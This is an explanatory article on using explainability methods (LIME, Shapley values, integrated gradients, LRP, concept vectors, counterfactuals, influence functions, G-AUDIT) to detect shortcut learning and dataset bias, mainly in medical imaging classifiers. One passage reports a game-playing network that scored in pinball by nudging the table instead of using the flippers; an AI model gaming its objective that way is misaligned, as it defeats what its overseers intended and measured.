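# Using explanations of AI systems to find dataset bias and support safety assurance

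## How a biased dataset yields a model that is right for the wrong reason

Explainable artificial intelligence is research into methods that show people why an AI system produced a given output. Some methods point to parts of the input, others to human concepts inside the model or to examples from the training data. Developers and auditors use them to find out whether a system has learned a coincidental pattern in its data instead of the task, and to support the claim that it is safe enough to deploy. These methods are needed because a model can give right answers for a reason that no longer holds outside the laboratory.

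### Learning from examples

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a category, for instance an X-ray to "ill" or "healthy". To build one, developers collect examples, attach the correct answer (the label) to each, and split the collection at random into a training set and a test set. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the training labels as closely as possible. The developers then measure accuracy on the test set, which was not used in training, to catch a model that has only memorized its examples. This check relies on the assumption that both sets came from the same source in the same way.

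Training does not specify how the model should reach the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified test images that followed the same pattern, but it dropped to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned to use location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) were each enough to classify both the training set and the test set, so the algorithm could fit the data without using shape.

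Location is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. The statistical link between that feature and the label is a spurious correlation. Researchers call a model that relies on a shortcut a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the horse answered correctly about 90 percent of the time. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) recount in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered the horse was responding to small, unintended changes in its handler's expression and posture.

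The best-known machine counterpart comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), which compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public photograph collection. Both had excellent test accuracy. In horse pictures, the neural network relied most on the horse and its rider, while the other classifier, an older design, relied mainly on a source tag that happened to appear on horse photographs.

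Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, not on how strong the correlation is. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Waterbirds do appear in front of water more often, so the correlation between background and label exists outside the dataset. It is spurious only because the developers want the model to judge the bird. If they wanted it to judge habitat, the background would be the proper feature. Other correlations arise purely from how the data was collected, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird photos and none of the landbird photos. Because the same dataset can serve either task, no statistic computed from it can determine which features are improper, so someone who knows the task has to decide.

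Dataset bias is the wider term, covering any systematic difference between the collected data and the cases the system will be used on, including unequal treatment of groups of people. A confounder, in its causal sense, is a common cause of both the feature and the label. For example, if a hospital puts metal tags on its X-rays and also treats unusually ill patients, the hospital is a confounder because it accounts for both the tags and the high rate of illness. Many machine learning papers use "confounder" loosely to mean the shortcut feature itself, which the same survey advises against.

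### A worked example

A hypothetical dataset contains 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 of ill patients and 500 of healthy ones. A hospital tag is visible on 475 of the ill patients' X-rays and 25 of the healthy patients'. One model uses only the tag and predicts "ill" whenever it is present. Another uses only the lungs and is right 92% of the time, with or without a tag. Both models are then tested on a set with the same proportions.

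| | X-rays | Tag-only model | Lung-reading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, tag | 475 | 100% | 92% |
| Ill, no tag | 25 | 0% | 92% |
| Healthy, tag | 25 | 0% | 92% |
| Healthy, no tag | 475 | 100% | 92% |
| **Ordinary test accuracy** | 1,000 | **95%** | **92%** |
| **Average group accuracy** | | **50%** | **92%** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | **0%** | **92%** |

Each of the top four rows is a group of examples that share a label and a value of the suspected shortcut. Ordinary accuracy weights the groups by size, which gives the tag-only model (475 + 475) / 1,000, or 95%. Average group accuracy weights every group equally, so the same model gets (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4, or 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four group accuracies.

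If the tag-only model is used at a hospital where tags are unrelated to illness, the same share *t* of ill and healthy patients will carry a tag. The model will be right about *t* of the ill and 1 − *t* of the healthy. If half the patients are ill, its accuracy is ½*t* + ½(1 − *t*) = 50%, whatever *t* is. When illness is rarer, accuracy can be misleadingly high. If 10% of patients are ill and 10% carry tags, the model is 82% accurate but misses nine of every ten ill patients.

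The table also shows why test accuracy cannot reveal the fault. The two groups in which tag and illness disagree make up 5% of the test set, so getting all of them wrong lowers accuracy by five points. A lung-reading model that was right 95% of the time in every group would have the same score as the tag-only model. Worse, a developer who used test accuracy to choose between the two models in the table would pick the one that reads tags. Collecting ten times as many X-rays in the same way would not change any of these percentages.

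Training has the same weakness. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines the usual training objective as the expected loss (a measure of error) over all groups, with each group weighted by its frequency: L_avg = Σ p_g L_g, where p_g is the share of examples in group *g* and L_g is the loss on that group. The largest group loss, L_wg = max L_g, exposes a shortcut, but the usual objective does not include it. If the tag is easier to learn than the signs of disease, an algorithm that minimizes L_avg will tend to favor the tag.

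Measuring accuracy separately for each group solves this problem only if someone already suspects the tag and has recorded which X-rays carry it. Each group also needs enough examples. A test set of 200 with these proportions has five untagged ill patients, so a single X-ray changes that group's accuracy by 20 percentage points. If every ill patient had a tag and no healthy patient did, a model that used only the tag would score 100%, and there would be no untagged ill patients or tagged healthy patients on which to measure its failure.

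Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented a similar real case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, which suggests that much of its success came from telling the hospitals apart. It reached 0.815 at a third hospital system, in Indiana.

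That drop alone is weak evidence, since Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases and the hospitals differed in patients and labeling. A more convincing experiment in the study used training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between Mount Sinai and NIH. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at each, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The stronger spurious correlation made the model look better at the hospitals it was trained on but perform worse elsewhere. The results in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* also fit this pattern, since its models lost half their predictive performance at other hospitals.

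### Technical shortcuts and bias against groups of people

Tags, scanner types and the black padding that brings images to a standard size are technical shortcuts, which come from the equipment and routines that produced the data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other medical examples, including surgical ink on photographs of skin and the chest drains visible in some X-rays. Bias against groups of people is a different kind of fault. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines it as a difference in performance against, or in favor of, a subpopulation. The paper focuses on underdiagnosis, where the system wrongly reports that a patient is healthy and the patient goes untreated.

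A technical shortcut can cause this second fault. Suppose the 25 untagged ill patients in the example come mostly from a clinic that does not use tags and serves one ethnic community. The tag-only model classifies all of them as healthy. The model therefore underdiagnoses that community, even though it has no information about anyone's ethnicity.

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) found the conditions for such a chain in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumor slides. Each hospital fixes, stains and scans tissue a little differently. Networks could identify the submitting hospital almost perfectly, with average AUCs between 0.964 and 0.998 depending on the cancer. Because hospitals serve different populations, these technical traces also revealed patients' ethnicity. The traces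 inflated the reported accuracy too. When the team used each hospital's slides for either training or validation, but not both, 20 of 56 clinical and genetic features that had seemed predictable from the slides no longer were. *RadDiff* (2026), citing earlier work by Lotter, notes that recording settings in chest X-rays make some racial groups' images look less abnormal, so that models overlook disease.

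Some bias against people has a human rather than a technical origin. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon that learned to prefer men from past human decisions. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

A gap between groups also does not prove that a model uses group membership. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that disease classifiers encode information about patients' age, race and sex in their internal features, and that error rates differed between age groups by as much as 30%. Across many trained models, those that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age and the finding "healthy". This is good reason to suspect that the models use these attributes, but Yang,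 Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may encode an attribute without using it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, add that racial gaps in X-ray diagnosis tend to disappear in analyses that control for age, sex and the distribution of diseases.

### What an explanation can be for

Test accuracy does not settle these questions, and group accuracy settles them only for shortcuts that someone has thought of. An explanation may help suggest a fault, confirm one, or show that none exists, but these uses require very different amounts of evidence.

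Using an explanation to suggest a possible fault requires the least evidence. A heatmap colors each region of an image by its contribution to the model's output. If it highlights the tag on a single X-ray, someone should check whether the model relies on tags, since following a false lead only takes some time.

To confirm the fault, the developers must show that the output depends on the tag, for example by erasing the tag from an ill patient's X-ray and seeing the answer change to "healthy". One sound demonstration is enough to show that the dependence exists, but they need many more to learn how often it matters.

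Showing that no fault exists is logically the hardest, because the claim covers every input the system will meet and every improper feature, including those nobody has named. If a thousand heatmaps show no color over the tag, the model may still be relying on the scanner or the padding, or may use the tag in the next X-ray. People may also be unable to recognize the cue when they look at it. Models in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* identified patients' race from chest X-rays with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 within bands of body-mass index, which radiologists cannot do by eye. In the pneumonia study, an average of 36 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty, so the cue was not confined to one spot that a heatmap could mark.

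A clean result is still some evidence that a model is sound, but its strength depends on how often the method misses shortcuts. Suppose half of all models rely on a shortcut, and a method detects 80% of those with no false alarms. Of 100 models, 50 sound ones and 10 faulty ones pass, so a model that passes still has a one in six chance of being faulty. In practice, nobody knows the detection rate for shortcuts nobody has thought of. A developer can defend a narrower claim, such as that the model does not depend on a listed set of tags and scanners at a named hospital. Explanations can support this kind of claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

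The conclusions an explanation can support also depend on its scope. An explanation of one decision covers a single output, such as why the model labelled this X-ray "ill" because of the tag. A description of the whole model states a general rule, such as "a tag means ill". Inferring that rule from explanations of individual decisions means generalizing from a sample, and the decisions that would contradict it may be in the smallest groups, where a sample can miss them.

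People can read some models directly, but others need explanations that developers add afterward. A short list of rules or a score with five named terms needs no separate explanation, and anyone who knows the task would notice "hospital tag" among the terms. No one can read the networks in the pneumonia study this way, because they took in images of 224 by 224 pixels and had 6,963,081 adjustable numbers. For such models, developers use a separate method to estimate, after training, what the output depended on. The estimate can be wrong even where the model is right, and Pathak and colleagues warn that these methods often produce plausible but misleading results.

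## Explaining a single decision

There are four main ways to explain a single output. Attribution gives each part of the input a score. A concept vector measures how the output responds to a property people can name, such as blur. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly altered input that gets a different output. Training-data attribution ranks the training examples by their influence on the output. An auditor's choice depends partly on access. Some methods only require sending inputs to the model and recording its outputs, while others use its internal numbers, which outsiders often cannot obtain.

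### LIME: fitting a simple model around one input

Many attribution methods approximate the output by a sum, g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is absent. The coefficient φᵢ is the feature's score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six existing methods share this form. The methods differ in how they define "absent" and how they find the coefficients.

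*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which estimates how much each part of an input influenced a model's decision. For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar neighboring pixels, makes many copies with random patches grayed out, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from the patches left visible. It chooses the linear model *g* that minimizes Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where *f* is the model being explained, π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original image, and Ω(g) penalizes explanations with too many terms.

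LIME works on any classifier because it needs only the model's outputs, but it needs many of them. With 2016 hardware, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree model from 5,000 altered copies of the input took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a Google image network, took about ten minutes.

In the best-known demonstration, researchers deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions, including one wolf mistaken for a husky and one husky mistaken for a wolf, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible cue. After seeing which image patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned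 snow or background. Some of the change may come from asking the same students twice, and a shortcut this strong is easy to detect.

A less artificial example in the same paper is a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% test accuracy. LIME's highest-scoring words included "Posting", from the message header. This word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects.

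LIME can only assign weights to the pieces into which someone has divided the input. *Why Should I Trust You?* gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers every patch, so the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the label. A linear *g* can also fit badly if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input. A large fitting error gives some warning of this.

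### Shapley values and the tagged X-ray

Suppose a model's output for "ill" is 0.1 when an X-ray shows neither a hospital tag nor a lesion (a patch of diseased tissue). The output is 0.7 with the tag alone, 0.3 with the lesion alone, and 0.9 with both. To explain the output of 0.9, an attribution method must divide the increase of 0.8 from 0.1 between the tag and the lesion.

Shapley values come from a 1953 rule for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. When the rule is used to explain a model's decision, the players are the input features. Each feature's score is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

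| Order | Tag adds | Lesion adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, then lesion | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| Lesion, then tag | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.6** | **0.2** |

The order makes no difference here because the two effects add. But if the lesion alone also gave 0.7, whichever feature came first would add 0.6 and the other only 0.2, so each would average 0.4. Erasing just the tag from the full X-ray would then lower the output by only 0.2, which understates the tag's effect, because the lesion alone would keep the output at 0.7. Calculating Shapley values avoids that error because it involves trying every combination of features.

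For *d* features, the formula is φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]. The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* in a random order. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given *v*, these are the only additive scores that satisfy three conditions: the scores sum to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature's contribution stays the same or grows in every combination.

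Calculating exact Shapley values for d features takes 2^d combinations. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider this generally infeasible above 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead samples combinations and fits a weighted regression, much as LIME does, with weights chosen so that using every combination would give the exact Shapley values. It needs only the model's outputs. For models made of decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP uses the tree structure to calculate exact values quickly.

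### How the baseline changes the scores

The scores of 0.6 and 0.2 compare the X-ray with a baseline, which here is an X-ray that has neither feature. A different baseline gives different scores for the same model and X-ray. The table below uses the 1,000 X-rays from the previous section, assuming that every ill patient has a visible lesion and no healthy patient does.

| Baseline | Tag | Lesion | Sum |
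|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray with neither feature | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Tagged X-ray without a lesion | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Dataset average, absent features drawn independently | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Dataset average, absent features inferred from present ones | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

In every row, the scores sum to 0.9 minus the output at the baseline. When the baseline also has a tag, the tag's score is zero, even though the model still relies on the tag just as much. A developer who compares X-rays only with others from the same tagged collection would therefore miss the shortcut.

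The last two rows differ because tag and lesion usually occur together. If the software infers absent features from present ones, a lesion makes a tag 95% likely, so the lesion gets part of the credit for the tag. The effect is more serious for a model that ignores lesions and outputs 0.9 with a tag and 0.1 without. Drawing the absent features independently gives the tag 0.40 and the lesion zero, but inferring them gives the tag 0.22 and the lesion 0.18, so the model appears to rely on lesions almost as much as on tags.

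Researchers disagree about which calculation is right. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend independent draws for almost all uses. Aas and colleagues object that these draws test the model on combinations that real data never contain, and can give correlated features implausibly large scores. This objection matters less when looking for shortcuts, because an untagged X-ray with a lesion is the kind of rare case the developer needs to know about. It matters more when the combination is physically impossible, because the model's output may then be irrelevant to how it is used.

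### Attribution from inside the network

A neural network also allows a faster approach that uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes slightly. One backward calculation through the network gives the gradient for all pixels. However, the gradient can understate a pixel's importance if the output has leveled off. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 1 its slope is only 0.034, so the gradient makes the feature look almost irrelevant.

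Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed, corrects this by adding up gradients along the whole route from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the baseline image changes gradually into the real one. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), so the feature in the example gets the full 0.993. The method needs access to the network's gradients, and Sundararajan and colleagues say it takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. By contrast, a single Shapley ordering for an image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 runs of the model.

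The two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because changing the 3 slightly would have no effect. Shapley values give each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

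Integrated gradients can miss technical shortcuts because its factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for any pixel that matches the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model with an all-zero baseline, where a blood sugar level of 0 would get no importance even though it would be fatal. The baseline for images is often black, so if a network relied on the black padding around an X-ray, every padding pixel would score zero. A blurred copy of the image is a common alternative, but it gives low scores to pixels that resemble their neighbors, as padding pixels do. Averaging over many random baselines is safer because a pixel will seldom match them all.

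Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes it backward as relevance, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is neuron *i*'s contribution to neuron *j* and *k* runs over all the neurons feeding *j*. If a neuron has relevance 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer (the conservation rule), so the pixel scores sum to the output, Σ Rₚ = f(x).

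LRP takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, so it is practical for producing the thousands of heatmaps needed to search a dataset by clustering. It requires full access to the network. LRP produced the horse heatmaps described in the previous section, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* also applied it to a network that played a pinball video game better than people. The heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers. Inspection showed that the network scored by nudging the virtual table so that the ball passed back and forth over a high-value switch. Nudging a real machine this way would probably end the turn.

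Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function, because its scores depend on how each network is built. Sarpong and Commey add that under some propagation rules, an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance. The conservation rule prevents neither problem, because it fixes the total relevance but doesn't ensure that the right pixels receive it.

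Another limit of all these heatmaps is that they show where the evidence is but not what it is. If a heatmap highlights the lungs, the model could be detecting disease or the scanner's characteristic grain in the same pixels.

The problem is smaller when the input is a table of named columns. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares two networks, with accuracies of 86.5% and 87.1%, that predicted whether intensive-care patients were ready to come off a ventilator. It uses DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero in the less accurate network, while age and gender scored higher in the other. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, since leaving out a protected attribute rarely removes the risk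 of bias.

### Concept vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), looks inside the network for concepts, such as gender or blur, that do not correspond to a single input feature or patch of a photograph. The developer defines each concept with examples after training, so the original dataset does not need labels for it.

To test whether a diagnosis depends on blur, the developer collects blurred and sharp images and passes both sets through the network. At a chosen layer, each image produces a list of numbers called activations. The developer then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the blurred side.

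The next step measures how moving the activations in that direction affects the diagnosis. For an image *x* with activations *a*, the sensitivity is S(x) = ∇h(a) · v, where h(a) is the score for "ill" that the rest of the network computes from *a*. If there were only two activations, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and ∇h(a) = (2, −1), then S(x) would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Because this is positive, moving the activations slightly toward "blurred" would raise the score for "ill".

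The usual TCAV score is the share of a class's images that have positive sensitivity. If S is positive for 80 of 100 X-rays classified as ill, the score is 0.8. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages the sensitivities themselves, so that strong responses count for more. A direction fitted to arbitrary images will also have some sensitivity, so for either score, developers repeat the procedure with random images in place of the concept images and use a t-test to check whether the difference could be due to chance.

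The method requires activations and gradients but little computation. It takes one pass for each example image, a linear fit, and one gradient for each image tested. Collecting good examples is harder. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" affects a network's output for "doctor", and notes that a concept may be spread over the whole image. If the photographs of women in the example set were also taken in brighter rooms, the vector would mix gender with brightness. For blur, the developer can easily avoid this problem by blurring copies of the same images, so that the two sets differ in nothing else.

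The two steps support different claims that are easy to confuse. A successful linear fit shows that the network encodes a property but, as the previous section noted, does not prove that the network uses it. The sensitivity is evidence about use, but it describes only the effect of very small changes, so, like pixel gradients, it can miss a dependence when the output has leveled off. The developer also has to think of the concept first. Sparse autoencoders, a dataset-wide search method, partly remove that requirement.

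### Counterfactual explanations

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a counterfactual explanation as a minimally changed input that would flip the model's decision. Comparing it with the original input reveals features the model relies on. For a model f and an input x, the software looks for the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) falls on the other side of the decision threshold.

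In the tagged X-ray example, suppose the model reports "ill" when its output is above 0.5. Removing the lesion lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.7, so the answer is still "ill". Removing the tag instead lowers it to 0.3, and the answer becomes "healthy". The counterfactual is the same X-ray without the tag, and a doctor can see from it that the answer wrongly depends on the tag, without knowing anything about attribution scores.

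The example works because the change is small, realistic and confined to one thing. If the tag and a shadow on the lung disappeared together, no one could tell whether the model was relying on a shortcut or on signs of disease. The change must be realistic because many networks change their answer in response to faint noise that people cannot see. This noise alters the pixels very little, so a search for the nearest x′ will often find it unless the software also requires a plausible image. McDermid and colleagues treat inputs altered by such noise separately, as adversarial examples, which developers use to make models more robust.

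These requirements can conflict, especially for demographic attributes. Realistically changing a patient's apparent sex on a chest X-ray alters body shape and tissue density across the image, so the change is neither small nor limited to one feature. There is also no settled way to measure "small", and McDermid and colleagues describe the choice of distance measure as a continuing research question. Counting changed pixels would make a slight blur count as a very large change, although a person would call it one change.

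Searching for counterfactuals in tabular data may require only the model's outputs. Images usually require a generative model to produce realistic alternatives, and training one can take more resources than producing the explanation. If the generative model is trained on the same biased dataset, it may also learn to associate tags with lesions and remove both. When the alternatives are good, counterfactuals can reveal both local marks and diffuse properties, including ones nobody listed in advance.

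### Training-data attribution by influence functions

Sometimes the fault lies in particular training examples, such as X-rays labelled with the wrong diagnosis. The direct way to measure an example's influence is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Doing this for each of 1,000 examples requires training 1,000 new models.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If a training example *z* were removed from a set of *n*, the loss on a test input *t* would change by approximately (1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z). The gradients ∇L(t) and ∇L(z) describe how the loss on each example would change with the model's adjustable numbers. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and reflects how tightly the training data as a whole constrain those numbers. A negative value means that removing *z* would reduce the error on *t*, so *z* may have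 contributed to it.

A model that outputs the average of its training labels illustrates the estimate. Of its 100 labels, 99 are 0 and one is 1 by mistake, so its output is 0.01. With a loss of half the squared error, *H* is 1 and the gradient for the wrong label is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. The formula predicts that removing this label will change the output by −0.99/100 = −0.0099, and the true change is −0.01.

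The method is much harder to apply to large networks. For the pneumonia network in the previous section, *H* would have about 48 trillion entries, so software has to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a point where the loss is lowest, which is often not true of deep networks. The method requires both the training data and the model's internals, so it is mainly for developers. McDermid and colleagues likewise consider influential examples more useful for making a model robust during training than for explaining its outputs directly.

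Ranking training examples by their effect on a decision works better for finding wrong labels than shortcuts, because a single mislabeled example can have a large effect. If a model learns the same rule from 475 tagged X-rays, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score. The ranking can still point to the shortcut if nearly all the top examples have a tag, but a person has to notice the pattern.

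### Models that people can read directly

Another option is to use a readable model from the start, such as a short list of rules. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds the results, f(x) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ), so anyone can plot how age or blood pressure affects the output. A concept bottleneck is a network with two stages. The first scores named concepts, such as "fluid in the lung", and the second computes the answer from those scores alone.

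In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for using such models in high-stakes decisions. Rudin argued that a separate explanation of a model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Users then have two models to check instead of one. Rudin also disputed the belief that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. A rule list using only age, sex and number of past offenses predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula is secret. People affected by the rule list can see that it uses age and sex, and can object.

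McDermid and colleagues reply that there is a real trade-off between performance and explainability. They accept that readable models may be the right choice where understanding the model is essential, but consider them less powerful than many alternatives and possibly too weak for some tasks. They doubt that drivers of self-driving cars could use an explanation at the moment of decision, so a stronger model with methods for investigating incidents afterward may be justified there. *Why Should I Trust You?* adds that a linear model with thousands of terms is not readable in practice, and one limited to five or ten terms is unsuitable for text.

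Developers can settle much of this disagreement for a particular task by measurement. With tabular data, a developer can train both kinds of model and compare their average and worst-group accuracy. If the scores are close, there is little reason to prefer the opaque model. Raw images are harder because individual pixels mean nothing to a reader. A concept bottleneck only partly helps because its first stage is still an opaque network, which might detect "fluid in the lung" from the hospital tag. The second stage would then look medically sensible even though the first stage relied on a shortcut.

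A readable model can still learn a shortcut, and a reader may not recognize it. For example, a rule that mentions a postcode may look wrong only to someone who knows which community lives there.

### Matching the method to the suspected bias

| Suspected bias | Method that could show it | Access needed | How it could be missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localized mark, such as a tag or padding | Attribution heatmap; counterfactual with the mark removed | Outputs for LIME and Kernel SHAP; internals for integrated gradients and LRP | The baseline contains the same mark or color |
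| Diffuse property, such as blur or scanner grain | Concept vector; counterfactual that changes only that property | Internals for concept vectors; usually a generative or editing tool for counterfactuals | Nobody thinks of the concept, or its examples differ in other ways |
| Demographic attribute | Attribution if it is an input column; otherwise a concept vector or counterfactual | Outputs or internals, plus examples of each group | Other features stand in for the attribute |
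| Mislabeled training data | Influence functions | Internals and the training data | Many examples share the same error, so each has little influence |

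## Searching a whole dataset for shortcuts

Each method in the previous section explains one output at a time, so a developer still has to choose which outputs to look at. If a shortcut decides 1% of a model's answers, ten randomly chosen heatmaps have less than a 10% chance of including one of those answers. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 300 heatmaps, and the person looking must also recognize the cue. Viewing a heatmap for each of the 9,963 photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, at 30 seconds each, would take one person 83 hours.

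Averaging the heatmaps does not help. In an example from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, a network recognizes some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, but the average heatmap highlights only the center of the image.

Automated searches produce a short list of candidates for a person to judge. Some examine the data and can show that a shortcut is available, but not that a model uses it. Others examine a trained model, and their results apply only to that model.

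### Ranking recorded attributes with G-AUDIT

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduced G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing). The team was from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and npj Digital Medicine published the paper in 2026. G-AUDIT needs a record of each example's attributes, such as the patient's age or the size of the original image, and gives every attribute two scores.

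Utility measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. It is the mutual information MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the X-ray example from the first section, half the patients are ill, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing whether an X-ray has a tag makes one label 95% likely, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The tag's utility is therefore 0.71 bits, before a small adjustment for chance.

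Detectability measures whether a model could read the attribute from the input. If it couldn't, the attribute is harmless even if its utility is high. The software trains a separate network to predict the attribute from the image, then calculates the mutual information between the network's predictions and the true values. It rotates which images are used for training and which for testing, so that every image contributes to the measurement.

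A network might predict that a tag is present just by recognizing the illness, so G-AUDIT trains separate networks on ill and healthy patients. But where the input determines the label, splitting the data by label can create correlations that do not otherwise exist. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of trauma wounds and an unrelated condition that also raises the risk of death. Among patients who died, those without trauma wounds are more likely to have had the other condition. G-AUDIT omits the split in such cases, so its user should know whether the label depends on the input or the input on the label, or run it both with and without the split.

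Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with "malignant" or "benign" as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
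| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image size has no medical connection to cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. The networks could detect the original size even after the team resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels. Skin color has no utility here, but a model could still work less well on some skin colors. If only 2% of the photographs showed dark skin, and those patients had the usual cancer rate, skin color would have zero utility and the model could still fail on them.

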